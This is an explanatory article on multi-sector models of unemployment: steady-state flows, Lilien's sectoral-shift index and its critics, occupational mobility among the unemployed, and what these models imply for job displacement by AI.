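# Multi-sector models of unemployment and the spread of AI job displacement

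## Unemployment flows, spell length and occupational change

Multi-sector models of unemployment describe an economy with many occupations or industries, where people who lose a job in one can wait for jobs there to return or look for work in another. Economists use these models to study how such choices affect total unemployment, mostly in recessions. In *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle*, Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023) fitted one to US data from 1983 to 2014 and found that unemployed workers spend more of their time waiting when the economy is weak, which lengthens unemployment spells and deepens recessions. Workers who lose jobs to large language models, which can now do many of the tasks in clerical work, programming and customer service, also have to choose between waiting and looking elsewhere.

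### How flows set the unemployment rate

The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) without a job. The pool of unemployed people turns over quickly. The separation rate, s, is the share of employed people who lose or leave their job and become unemployed in a month. The job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find a job in a month.

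Call the number of employed people E and the number of unemployed people U. Each month sE people enter unemployment and fU people leave it. When the two flows are equal the pool stays the same size, and economists call this the steady state. If L is the labor force, then E is L − U, so the condition becomes s(L − U) = fU. Solving for the unemployment rate u, which is U/L, gives

u = s / (s + f)

The average length of a spell, meaning one unbroken period of unemployment, depends only on f, the chance that a jobless worker finds a job in a given month. If f is the same every month, the average spell lasts 1/f months, just as it takes six rolls of a die, on average, to throw a six.

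If the monthly separation rate s is 1.5% and the job-finding rate f is 30%, unemployment settles at 4.8% and the mean spell lasts 3.3 months. If employers then hire more slowly and f falls to 25%, unemployment rises to 5.7%. It rises by the same amount if f stays at 30% and s rises to 1.8%, because the steady-state unemployment rate depends only on the ratio of s to f, and both changes raise that ratio from 5% to 6%.

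| | Starting point | Slower hiring | More job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation rate (s) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Job-finding rate (f) | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Mean spell | 3.3 months | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |
| People entering unemployment each month | 1,430 | 1,415 | 1,700 |
| People jobless for six months or more | 560 | 1,010 | 670 |

Two different shocks can therefore produce the same unemployment rate. When job loss rises, nearly 300 more people become unemployed every month, but they leave unemployment as quickly as people did before. When hiring slows, people with jobs are barely affected, but the unemployed stay out of work longer, and the number out of work for six months or more rises by about four-fifths. In this example, only slower hiring changes the duration distribution, which is the share of the unemployed at each spell length.

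The formula works even though no real economy is ever quite in a steady state, because the pool of unemployed people turns over so fast. In the example, either change moves unemployment more than four-fifths of the way from 4.8% to 5.7% within six months. Shimer (2007), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, compared the formula with the actual monthly US unemployment rate since 1948 and found a correlation of 0.99. To see which rate mattered more, Shimer then held one at its average and let the other vary. Changes in job finding accounted for about three-quarters of the fluctuations in unemployment since 1948, and for 95% of the rise in the recessions of 1991 and 2001.

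The two rates can also drift together over decades without showing up in the headline number. Weingarden (2017), in *Job Reallocation and Unemployment in Equilibrium*, a note for the Federal Reserve, put the US averages for 1967 to 2016 at 2.5% a month for separations and 40.7% for job finding, which implies unemployment of 5.8%. For the last five of those years both rates were lower, at 2.3% and 36.3%, and the implied unemployment rate was 6.0%. So fewer people were losing jobs and those who did were taking longer to find new ones, yet the rate had hardly moved. (Weingarden's figures run higher than the ones in the example partly because they include people who pass through a period of not looking for work on their way in or out of unemployment.)

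The simple formula leaves such people out, which matters for automation. A 60-year-old bookkeeper who loses a job to software and retires lowers employment without adding to unemployment. The formula also treats all unemployed people as equally likely to find work. Some have a much better chance than others, so a mean spell of four months may be a mixture of many short spells and a few very long ones.

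### Gross, net and excess mobility

Unemployed people are occupational stayers if their next job is in the same occupation as their last, and movers if it is in a different one. About 44% of US workers who go through unemployment are movers, under Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's broad occupational categories. This share alone does not show which occupations are growing or shrinking.

Suppose that in one year 40 unemployed clerks become salespeople and 36 unemployed salespeople become clerks. Gross mobility counts every change of occupation, so it is 76. Net mobility is the part that changes the occupations' sizes, which is the 4 people clerical work loses to sales on balance. The other 72 moves cancel out and are called excess mobility. If 200 unemployed people from the two occupations found jobs that year, the gross rate is 38%, the net rate 2% and the excess rate 36%.

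For more than two occupations, Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers count the movers into and out of each one. Net mobility is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two counts, because every net loss for one occupation is a net gain for another. Excess mobility is the sum of the smaller count in each occupation. In the example, this correctly gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4 net moves and 36 + 36 = 72 excess moves. Moves can cancel even if no two occupations trade workers directly. If one clerk goes into sales, one salesperson starts driving a truck and one truck driver becomes a clerk, all three moves are excess.

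If software took over part of the clerks' work, 50 clerks might go into sales while only 26 salespeople became clerks. Gross mobility would still be 76, but net mobility would rise from 4 to 24. AI would probably have a similar effect if it shrank one occupation and spared another. Excess mobility has more to do with individuals, since one clerk's prospects in clerical work can fade while another person's improve, whatever is happening to clerical work in general. Among the US unemployed, excess moves make up about 90% of gross mobility, which is a large part of why Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers trace unemployment in recessions to the career prospects of individual workers. An automation shock that hit whole occupations would differ from these changes in individual prospects.

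### AI exposure

To estimate which occupations such a shock would hit, researchers usually start from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used measure. It draws on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into about 19,000 tasks, and classifies each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person with no loss of quality. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and falls into a weaker category if this would require software built on top of the model. All other tasks are unexposed. Human raters and GPT-4 labeled the tasks separately.

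An occupation's score then depends on how much weight the software category gets. The lowest version (alpha) ignores those tasks, the middle one (beta) counts them at half weight, and the highest (zeta) counts them in full. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need extra software, scores 20%, 40% or 60%. On the human ratings, the average occupation has 14% of its tasks exposed by the lowest version and 46% by the highest. Eloundou and colleagues prefer the middle version, which puts 19% of US workers in occupations where at least half the tasks are exposed.

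Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that their raters came from a narrow range of occupations. A bigger limitation for studying unemployment is that the exposure score does not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. An accountant who can close the books in half the time may take on more clients or may lose the job, and the score is the same in either case. Eloundou and colleagues also did not try to predict when employers would start using the technology.

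Their ratings are also from 2023, and models have improved a lot since. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, simulated a worker using a chatbot on each O\*NET task and added up the time saved at each step. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. In 2023, the human raters judged that only 2.3% of occupations met that threshold with a chatbot alone. The two tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that scores from 2023 understate what AI can do today.

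### AI adoption

AI adoption is how far employers in an industry or occupation actually use AI. One way to measure it is by the share of job postings that list artificial intelligence or machine learning skills, which Ahn and Carollo (2026) calculate in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* using postings collected by the data company Lightcast. They assign adoption to workers by industry but exposure by occupation, because the people who install AI are often not the people it replaces. For example, a company may hire software engineers to build a chatbot that does the work of its customer service staff. Postings are an imperfect measure because they miss how existing employees use AI, and some mention AI only to warn applicants that it may screen their résumés.

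The other main source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which every two weeks asks a sample of US businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Ahn and Carollo checked their measure against it and found that industries with more AI job postings also report more AI use. The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and started asking about its use in any business function. The figure jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new question. Under the broader wording, the rate climbed from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*,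 reports that an executive order has since led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey. The rate for the period ending November 1 was 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have affected the series much.

Large firms use AI far more than small ones, so the share of firms that use it understates the share of workers those firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18% of firms with a November 2025 survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives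 in four countries and found that roughly 70% of firms use AI. Firms that report using AI may use it very little. According to the summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI do so in no more than three business functions, and 66% use it only to help with tasks that people still do.

Exposure and adoption often go together, but not always. Ahn and Carollo classify registered nurses in hospitals as highly exposed, but hospitals have adopted little AI by their job-postings measure. Car assemblers have low exposure but work in an industry that has adopted a lot. Wan and colleagues found little use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for 79% of the tasks on which they predict substantial time savings. Apart from limits built into chatbots, such as having no body, the main obstacles they identify are privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot cannot access.

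A shock may not yet have reached occupations with high exposure and low adoption, but it could still come if the obstacles to adoption are removed. Where exposure and adoption are both high, effects should already be visible, and Ahn and Carollo find that job-finding rates have dropped most for workers in these occupations since language models arrived.

Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers built their model for recessions. Because recessions end, jobless workers who wait have some reason to expect their old work to return. Automation may remove that work permanently, and in many occupations at once. It is an open question which parts of a recession model would still hold in that case.

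## Do shifts between sectors cause recessions?

Recessions hit some industries much harder than others. In 1982 the economist David Lilien argued that unemployment often rises because demand moves from some industries to others, and more workers are out of work during the time they need to follow it. Critics replied that spending falls throughout the economy in a recession and hits some industries harder because they are more sensitive to it. Automation that replaced clerks but not electricians would also move demand between occupations, so it matters how much unemployment such shifts have caused in the past.

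### Moving between islands

The idea that moving between labor markets creates unemployment goes back to Lucas and Prescott (1974), in *Equilibrium Search and Unemployment*. Their model divides the economy into many separate labor markets, called islands. Demand for each island's product rises and falls at random. When it falls, the workers there choose between staying and leaving for another island, and leaving means a period without a job.

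Some unemployment therefore exists even when the economy is doing well. If 0.5% of the labor force leaves its island every month and each move takes two months, 1% of the labor force is between islands at any time. But this share stays the same from year to year, because the model has so many islands that shocks to individual ones do not affect the total, as Pilossoph (2012) points out in *A Multisector Equilibrium Search Model of Labor Reallocation*. Unemployment rises only if more workers than usual move at the same time.

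### Lilien's index

Lilien thought that the need to move varied a lot from year to year, and measured it by how far employment growth differs between industries:

σ = √[ Σ (eᵢ/E) × (gᵢ − g)² ]

Here eᵢ/E is industry i's share of total employment, gᵢ is the growth rate of its employment, and g is the growth rate of total employment. The index, σ, is zero when all industries grow or shrink at the same rate, and it rises as their growth rates diverge. Squaring the differences gives extra weight to industries far from the average. Rissman (1986) says in *What is the natural rate of unemployment?* that this makes sense if large changes in an industry cause disproportionately more unemployment.

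From 1949 to 1980 the index averaged 2.5% across 11 broad sectors of the US economy, and unemployment tended to be higher when the index was higher. In *Cyclical Unemployment*, Abraham and Katz (1986) re-estimated the equation Lilien had relied on most, which also accounts for surprise changes in the money supply as a stand-in for swings in demand. They found that when the index was 1.3 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, unemployment was about 0.7 points higher in the same year. Lilien concluded that shifts between sectors explained at least half of the cyclical variation in unemployment since the Second World War. If so, raising total government spending would do little to reduce much of the unemployment in recessions.

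Rissman built on Lilien's work to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither in a slump nor overheated. The estimates ranged from 3.5% in early 1966 to 7.0% in 1981. But the index of shifts between industries was surprisingly low in the early 1980s, even though unemployment reached 10.6% at the end of 1982, the highest rate in Rissman's data. Such shifts do not seem to have caused that recession.

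### How a fall in demand raises the index

Abraham and Katz objected that a general fall in demand can raise the index too. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size, services and manufacturing. A pure shift between them, in which services grow by 2% and manufacturing shrinks by 2%, leaves total employment unchanged and gives an index of 2%. If instead services shrink by 1% and manufacturing by 5%, total employment falls by 3%, but each sector is still 2 points from the average, so the index is again 2%.

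This would matter less if recessions and booms both raised the index, since it would then have no particular link to unemployment. But slow-growing industries also tend to be the most sensitive to the business cycle. Suppose that in an ordinary year employment grows by 3% in services and 1% in manufacturing, and that each point by which the economy's growth falls short of its trend lowers employment growth by 1 point in services and 1.5 points in manufacturing.

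| | Pure shift | Ordinary year | Recession | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth relative to trend | 0 | 0 | −4 points | +2 points |
| Services employment | +2% | +3% | −1% | +5% |
| Manufacturing employment | −2% | +1% | −5% | +4% |
| Total employment | 0% | +2% | −3% | +4.5% |
| Dispersion index | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |

A recession widens the gap between the sectors and a boom narrows it, so the index rises and falls with unemployment even though workers have no new reason to change sector. Across the 11 US sectors, Abraham and Katz found a correlation of −0.52 between an industry's trend growth and its sensitivity to the cycle. The index could also rise in recessions if firms found it cheaper to cut staff quickly than to hire quickly.

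In *Cyclical Unemployment*, an earlier version of the same paper, Abraham and Katz (1984) tested whether demand alone could reproduce Lilien's evidence. They simulated an economy in which only total demand changed, using the actual gaps between US output and its trend from 1950 to 1982. The correlation between the index and the unemployment rate was 0.29 in the simulation and 0.28 in the real data. Lilien's correlation therefore cannot settle whether shifts between sectors cause recessions, though the simulation does not prove that demand produced the real correlation.

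The thesis *Sectoral shifts and aggregate unemployment* attributes most of the correlation between unemployment and the unevenness of employment growth across sectors to oil price shocks, which increase both. The unevenness that remains after removing the effect of these shocks explains very little of the movement in unemployment.

### What vacancies show

Abraham and Katz used job vacancies to distinguish shifts between sectors from a general fall in demand. If demand moves from factories to hospitals, hospitals will have openings that former factory workers cannot yet fill, so vacancies should rise together with unemployment. If demand falls everywhere, both will have fewer openings, so vacancies should fall as unemployment rises.

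The United States had no comprehensive count of vacancies at the time, so Abraham and Katz replaced unemployment in Lilien's equation with an index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 big-city newspapers, divided by total employment. When the dispersion index was one standard deviation higher, help-wanted advertising was about 9% lower. Advertising is an imperfect measure of vacancies, but it tracked them reasonably well in Minneapolis–St. Paul, where monthly counts existed for 1972 to 1981. British vacancy records for 1961 to 1981 gave a similar result.

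The test compares two extreme cases, and a real recession can combine them. Abraham and Katz acknowledge that people who lose their jobs when work shifts between sectors may spend less, which would lower demand elsewhere and hold vacancies down. Falling vacancies therefore show that weak demand dominates in recessions, but shifts could still add to unemployment.

Shifts between sectors may do more to explain why there is always some unemployment than why it rises in recessions. *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* measures these shifts by how much stock market returns differ between industries, which does not depend on employment growth. By this measure, shifts explain about 40% of unemployment on average, while ordinary business-cycle shocks better explain much of its movement over time.

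Neumann and Topel (1991), in *Employment Risk, Diversification, and Unemployment*, used data on US states since 1950 and found that lasting changes in the mix of industries cause temporary swings in unemployment. They also found less unemployment in places with a wider range of industries, provided workers can move between them. Ahn and Carollo instead describe the argument as one in which permanent shifts in demand create persistent pressure on structural unemployment, which comes from a mismatch between workers and jobs. Both could be true if lasting shifts keep arriving, because unemployment would stay higher even if the effect of each shift were temporary.

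### Construction workers after 2008

The collapse of the housing market revived the argument. Construction had lost many jobs, and some economists suspected that unemployment stayed high because construction workers were slow to find work in other industries.

Ayşegül Şahin, Joseph Song, Giorgio Topa and Giovanni Violante studied this by comparing where the unemployed were with where the vacancies were. Ahn and Carollo describe the resulting mismatch index as a measure of how much market tightness (vacancies per unemployed worker) varies between sectors. Mismatch lowers hiring even if the total numbers of vacancies and jobseekers stay the same. Suppose two occupations have 100 jobseekers each and 100 vacancies between them, and monthly hires in each occupation are half the square root of jobseekers times vacancies. In this standard model of hiring, doubling the vacancies in one occupation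 less than doubles its hires. With 50 vacancies in each occupation, employers hire about 71 people a month. With 90 in one and 10 in the other, they hire about 63.

The job-finding rate in this example drops from 35% to 32%. With a separation rate of 1.5%, steady-state unemployment rises from about 4.1% to 4.5%, a modest increase for such a lopsided distribution of vacancies. Based on Şahin and colleagues and a later version of Pilossoph's paper, Wiczer (2015) concludes in *Long-Term Unemployment* that shifts between sectors do not easily explain the rise in unemployment during the Great Recession.

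Pilossoph built a model with two sectors, construction and everything else. Each month, unemployed workers choose a sector based on pay, the chance of finding a job, and a personal preference that changes at random. Because of these preferences, some people move in each direction even when neither sector is in trouble, so gross mobility is larger than net mobility. Workers who switch sectors spend extra time unemployed while they learn what the new sector requires. Their unemployment spells in the model are 1.53 times as long as those of workers who stay, close to the US figure of 1.57, which Pilossoph did not use to fit the model.

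If moving between sectors took no extra time, unemployment between 1977 and 2012 would have been 0.55 percentage points lower on average, about a tenth of the total. Roughly two-thirds of that difference comes from movers' longer unemployment spells. The rest comes from workers who stay in a less productive sector because moving takes extra time. If they moved, employers would have more reason to post vacancies. Pilossoph considers the estimate a lower bound, because the model leaves out moves within the rest of the economy.

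But moving costs do not explain why unemployment jumped in 2008. Pilossoph simulated the recession again with the same total job losses but with construction's share of employment held constant, and unemployment due to moving hardly changed. More workers left construction in the actual recession, but fewer entered it, much as in the earlier example of clerks and salespeople.

The two changes cancel completely only if both sectors have the same number of unemployed workers. Using a simplified version of the model in which moving takes no extra time, Pilossoph derives how gross mobility responds to a shock that favors one sector over the other:

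change in gross mobility / change in net mobility = (1 − d)/(1 + d)

Here d is the number of unemployed workers in the favored sector divided by the number in the losing sector. If the losing sector has three times as many unemployed workers, d is 1/3 and the ratio is 1/2, so every 10 extra net moves come with 5 extra total moves. If the losing sector is the smaller one, as construction was, the ratio is negative and total moves fall slightly.

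Pilossoph's model has limits that matter for automation. Its separation rate is constant, so a shock to construction slows hiring there but does not cause layoffs. The 2012 paper also leaves the distinction between permanent and temporary declines to later work. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers add that in Pilossoph's model, and in Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Johannes Wieland's 2020 model, gross mobility stays constant or rises in recessions, while in US data it falls.

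Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers report that Chodorow-Reich and Wieland found that net reallocation and unemployment move together most strongly between the start of a recession and the recovery. A likely reason is that workers who leave a shrinking industry can find other jobs quickly in an expansion but not in a slump.

### Why some people stay unemployed for so long

Wiczer studied how unevenly unemployment falls on people and why so many stay jobless for six months or more, rather than how high unemployment rises. If all unemployed people had the same chance of finding a job each month, then at the job-finding rates the United States had between 1995 and 2013, people jobless for at least six months would have averaged 11.2% of the unemployed. The real share was 23.7%. Some people must therefore have a much lower chance of finding work than others, and Wiczer tested whether their occupations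 could be the reason.

In Wiczer's model, each broad occupation has its own productivity shocks, and some occupations are more sensitive to recessions than others. No survey directly measures an occupation's productivity, so Wiczer chose the shocks that make the model's job-finding rate in each occupation match the real one.

Workers can look for a job in another occupation, but their skills only partly transfer. To measure how far apart occupations are, Wiczer took O\*NET's scores for 35 skills, condensed them into three composite skills, and ranked every occupation from 0 to 1 on each. He then used a US household survey to compare newcomers' earnings with those of experienced workers. The productivity of a newcomer, as a share of an experienced worker's, comes out as

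exp(−0.207 − 0.276a − 0.557b − 0.275c)

where a, b and c are how much higher the new occupation ranks than the old one on each composite skill. Someone who moves to an occupation with identical ranks starts at 81% of an experienced worker's productivity. If the new occupation ranks 0.3 higher on all three skills, the figure is 58%.

Changing occupation also becomes harder in a recession. Suppose an experienced worker produces 100 a day, a newcomer produces 80, and each would get the equivalent of 70 from staying unemployed. Hiring the experienced worker creates a gain of 30 for the worker and employer to share, and hiring the newcomer creates a gain of 10. If productivity falls by 5%, the first gain shrinks by a sixth, to 25, and the second by 40%, to 6, so employers cut back most on hiring newcomers. A worker whose occupation is doing badly therefore has trouble finding a job there and more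 trouble than usual finding one elsewhere.

The model puts the average share of long-term unemployed at 16.4%, which is 69.5% of the actual share. If everyone had the same chance of finding a job, the model's figure would be only 47.2% of the actual share.

| 1995–2013 | Same chance for everyone | Wiczer's model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unemployed jobless for six months or more | 11.2% | 16.4% | 23.7% |
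| Average time unemployed so far | 3.2 months | 3.9 months | 4.9 months |

Occupations and skills add only about 22 percentage points to the 69.5% of long-term unemployment that the model produces, because the equal-chance benchmark already produces 47.2%. For 2008 to 2010 they add 15 points, since the model produces 72.9% and the benchmark 57.8%.

Occupations account for only part of those 22 points. When Wiczer gave every worker the average job-finding rate of their old occupation, without the rest of the model, mean unemployment duration rose from 3.18 months to 3.32. Much of the model's extra long-term unemployment arises because people from the same occupation look for work in different places, partly because of random personal preferences. The model also includes the extension of unemployment benefits from 6 to 24 months during the Great Recession, which added about 2.3 percentage points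 to the long-term share.

Wiczer also leaves out some other possible causes of long-term unemployment. For example, employers may avoid people who have been out of work for a long time, but in the model a long spell of unemployment doesn't reduce a person's chance of being hired. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers point out that long-term unemployment rose across occupations, which fits their emphasis on individual career prospects better than an explanation based on shocks to particular occupations.

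### If AI hits some occupations and spares others

By Lilien's reasoning, AI could raise unemployment even if total demand for workers did not fall, and vacancies would build up in the occupations it did not affect. Abraham and Katz's objection would still apply, because a growing gap between occupations exposed to AI and the rest could reflect an ordinary slowdown that hit the exposed ones harder. Ahn and Carollo try to address this by controlling for market tightness, industry and time period. They find that workers' chances of finding a job have become more unequal since the end of 2022, mostly because of AI.

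So far, though, their vacancy data look more like a loss of demand for some workers than a transfer of demand to others. Since 2023, market tightness has been below its pre-pandemic level for workers in occupations and industries with high AI exposure and adoption. For workers with low exposure, it has roughly returned to that level but has not risen noticeably above it. Abraham and Katz's test cannot identify the cause of such a loss, because vacancies would fall if AI removed jobs in some occupations and created none elsewhere, just as they do in a recession.

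Neumann and Topel's results suggest that the extra unemployment from a single lasting shift would eventually fade, and that places with a wide range of industries would fare better. Rissman argued that a steady decline in an industry probably causes less unemployment than an erratic one, because workers can see it coming and prepare.

In Pilossoph's model, the effect on unemployment depends on how many unemployed workers come from the exposed occupations. If they were a small share of the unemployed, as construction workers were, more people would leave those occupations and fewer would enter, so total moves would barely change. If they were most of the unemployed, total moves would rise, and so would unemployment due to moving. This assumes that many people would otherwise have moved into the exposed occupations and can easily go elsewhere instead.

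Wiczer's model implies that a displaced worker's prospects depend most on how well occupations with similar skills are doing. A bookkeeper might switch to payroll or insurance claims with little loss of productivity, but AI could reduce hiring in those jobs as well. The bookkeeper would then be left with occupations where they are much less productive, so long-term unemployment could rise a lot even if total unemployment rose only a little. A recession would make this worse, because employers would be least willing to hire people from other occupations.

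## How often jobless workers change occupation and how long it takes them

If shifts between sectors caused recessions in the way Lilien described, more unemployed people than usual would change occupation in a recession. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers found that fewer unemployed people change occupation when unemployment is high, and that those who do change take longer to find a job. Their data come from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), in which the US Census Bureau interviews the same households every four months for several years.

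Their sample consists of people who left a job, spent at least a month unemployed and then found another job, all between 1983 and 2014. They sorted the jobs into 21 major occupation groups, such as sales, construction, and office and administrative support, and compared each person's group before and after unemployment. These groups are broad, so a bookkeeper who becomes a payroll clerk counts as staying in the same occupation.

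### Correcting miscoded occupations

People describe their work to the interviewer, and a coder turns the description into an occupation code. Coders choose the wrong major group about 10% of the time. They get both jobs right for only about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of workers who return to their old occupation, so about one in five of these workers wrongly appears to have changed occupation.

To correct for this, Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers used a change in the survey. Interviewers asked everyone in the 1985 panel (the households that joined the survey that year) to describe their job afresh each time. In the 1986 panel they kept the old code for anyone who reported the same employer and the same main duties. The two panels overlapped for more than a year and represented the same population, so comparing them shows how often people who had not changed jobs appeared to change occupation. Let Γ be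 the table of probabilities that someone whose true occupation is i receives the code j. Two interviews apply these errors twice, so the table of apparent moves among people who really stayed put is

T = Γ × Γ

The matrix square root of T gives Γ, and applying the inverse of Γ to the observed moves removes the errors. The method assumes that errors depend only on a person's true occupation and that, for example, the number of clerks miscoded as salespeople equals the number of salespeople miscoded as clerks. It also applies error rates from the 1980s to interviews as late as 2014.

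Correcting for coding errors lowers the measured share of unemployed people who change occupation from 53% to 44%. It matters far more for people who remain employed, whose measured rate of occupation change between one interview and the next falls from 19.7% to 1.6%. This is because nearly all of them stay in the same occupation, and a coding error almost always makes them look as if they had moved. When someone really has changed occupation, a wrong code usually still shows a change.

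Net mobility, by contrast, is slightly higher after the correction. This is because the false moves recorded for workers who stayed in their occupation cancel out across occupations, while errors sometimes hide real moves.

### Who changes occupation

Among people unemployed for at least one month, 44.5% changed occupation, compared with 54.6% of those unemployed for at least nine months. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers call this relationship between occupational change and time unemployed the mobility-duration profile. It rises only moderately, so more than 40% of the long-term unemployed return to the occupation they left.

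Workers who have been unemployed longer are more likely to switch occupation, and there are two possible explanations. People may become more willing to leave their occupation as the months pass, or people who were always going to leave may take longer to find work. The rise in switching alone is not enough to distinguish between them. It appears among the unemployed in all occupations, so it does not seem to come from a few occupations whose workers are both slow to find jobs and eager to leave. It also appears among men and women and across education and race groups.

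Among unemployed workers, 52.6% of those aged 20 to 30 change occupation, compared with 39.7% of those aged 35 to 55. The share rises with time unemployed by about the same amount in both groups. Switching is also common in most occupations, and those in which more than 40% of the unemployed switch account for over 80% of all unemployment spells. Construction, at about 25%, is the only large occupation with a much lower rate.

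Workers who change occupation after one spell of unemployment often change again after a second. Among people who became unemployed a second time, 54.4% of those who had changed occupation after their first spell did so again, while 36.6% of those who had stayed in their occupation changed after their second. These figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 610 observations of people with more than one spell within a few years.

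Most moves between occupations cancel out, with net mobility at 4.3% of unemployment spells and excess mobility at 40.1%. The main exception is management, where net flows are large relative to gross flows. On net, routine manual jobs such as factory production lose workers, and non-routine manual jobs such as food service gain them.

### What happens in a recession

Jobless workers switch occupation less often when unemployment rises. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers estimate an elasticity of −0.145, so when the unemployment rate is 10% above its trend (5.5% instead of 5%, for example), the switching rate is about 1.4% lower, or 43.9% instead of 44.5%. If unemployment were twice its trend, the switching rate would be about 40%. The change is modest, but Lilien's argument requires switching to rise with unemployment.

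Without the correction for miscoding, the elasticity is only −0.088. More jobless workers stay in their occupation during recessions, so more are miscoded as switching, which makes the fall in switching look smaller. Long spells also make it look smaller, because they are more common in recessions and more likely to end in a switch. When Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers compared spells of equal length, they found a larger fall.

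Net flows between occupations, however, grow in recessions. The net outflow from routine manual jobs increases, as does the net inflow into non-routine manual jobs. Since total switching falls while net switching rises, excess mobility must fall by more than total switching does.

Jobless workers who change occupation also take longer to find work than those who stay, and the gap widens in recessions. Movers' spells last 0.4 months longer on average in an expansion and 0.9 months longer in a recession. Differences in movers' age, sex or education do not explain the increase, and neither do the occupations they leave or enter. Over the whole period the gap averages 0.7 months, and in a 2020 version of the paper Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers put it at 18% of a stayer's spell.

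Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers found that in downturns the average unemployment spell lengthens by about 35% more for workers who change occupation (movers) than for those who don't (stayers). Since the gap between the two groups grows by half a month, this implies that stayers' spells lengthen by roughly 1.4 months and movers' by 1.9. Movers are 44% of the total, so they account for only about half of the added time. Even if nobody changed occupation, unemployment spells would become much longer in a recession.

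### Why shrinking occupations do not explain this

Some of the evidence fits Lilien's account. Net flows between occupations increase in recessions and run from routine manual work toward services, and workers who change occupation take longer to find jobs.

One problem with this account is that these net flows involve few people. They make up 4.3% of spells, so only about one unemployed person in 23 has to change occupation to produce them. Even if recessions doubled that share, more than 90% of the unemployed would not need to move for occupations to change size as they do. The account also predicts that total switching should rise in a recession, but it falls.

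The decline of particular occupations also does not explain long-term unemployment well. About 45% of people who have been jobless for a full year eventually return to their old occupation, and few would if they had been out of work mainly because that occupation was dying. Long spells are also not confined to a few declining occupations. When the unemployment rate is 10% higher, spells last about 4% longer for people from routine manual jobs and about 3% longer for people from non-routine manual jobs, even though non-routine manual occupations are gaining workers.

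These data record only where people end up. Someone who returns to their old occupation after a year may have waited for it to recover, or may have applied for other kinds of work and been turned down. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model, in which workers choose to wait, is one possible explanation, but the survey does not show whether workers made that choice.

### Who is missing from the sample

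The sample leaves out the self-employed, members of the armed forces and farm workers. Self-employed people probably behave differently, since half of those who become unemployed go back to working for themselves. Excluding everyone who was self-employed at some point in a panel removes 11% of the monthly observations.

It also counts people on layoff who still have a job to return to as employed. Most would go back to their old employer and occupation, so counting them as unemployed would lower the switching rate. The 44.5% applies to people who have lost their tie to an employer, so it is better suited to studying automation than a figure that included temporary layoffs.

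Measures of occupational mobility among the unemployed exclude new entrants to the labor market because they have no previous occupation to compare with their new one. An occupation can shrink without any unemployed worker leaving it if employers hire fewer young people. Net mobility among the unemployed therefore understates how much the mix of occupations changes.

The sample also leaves out people who never found another job while they were in the survey, including those who retired. The main results hold when Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers add people who stopped looking for work for part of their time without a job, but these people also eventually found jobs.

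The period ends in 2014, before the pandemic and large language models. The monthly Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the official US unemployment rate, extends the evidence on recessions to 2019. The CPS elasticity without correction for miscoding is −0.087, almost identical to the uncorrected SIPP figure.

### Newer measurements

Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025), in *Confused about Careers*, repeated the correction using a 1994 redesign of the CPS, which gave them enough observations to estimate errors for more than 300 detailed occupations. Across broad groups, the error rate was 9.5%, against 9.7% in the SIPP data from the 1980s. This supports the assumption that error rates change little over time, at least for that decade. They also confirmed that switching falls more in recessions in the corrected data than in the raw data.

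Danish records show that excess mobility is real, though some economists have suspected that it comes mostly from coding errors. The records are a good check because employers report each worker's occupation and have legal reasons to get it right. *Danish Flexicurity and Occupational Mobility* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025) uses them to compare people who moved directly from one employer to another in Denmark with those who did so in the United States. In both countries, net flows were only about 2% to 5% of these job changes, far below the share of people who switched occupation. The comparison does not include the unemployed.

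| Workers | Number of occupations | Switching rate, uncorrected | Switching rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, through unemployment, 1983–2014 | 21 | 53% | 44% |
| US, through unemployment, 1980s | Over 300 | Nearly 67% | About 55% |
| US, directly between employers, 2011–2019 | 13 | 40% | 28% |
| US, directly between employers, 2011–2019 | 209 | 55% | 36% |
| Denmark, directly between employers, 2011–2019 | 13 | 22% | Not needed |
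| Denmark, directly between employers, 2011–2019 | 209 | 29% | Not needed |

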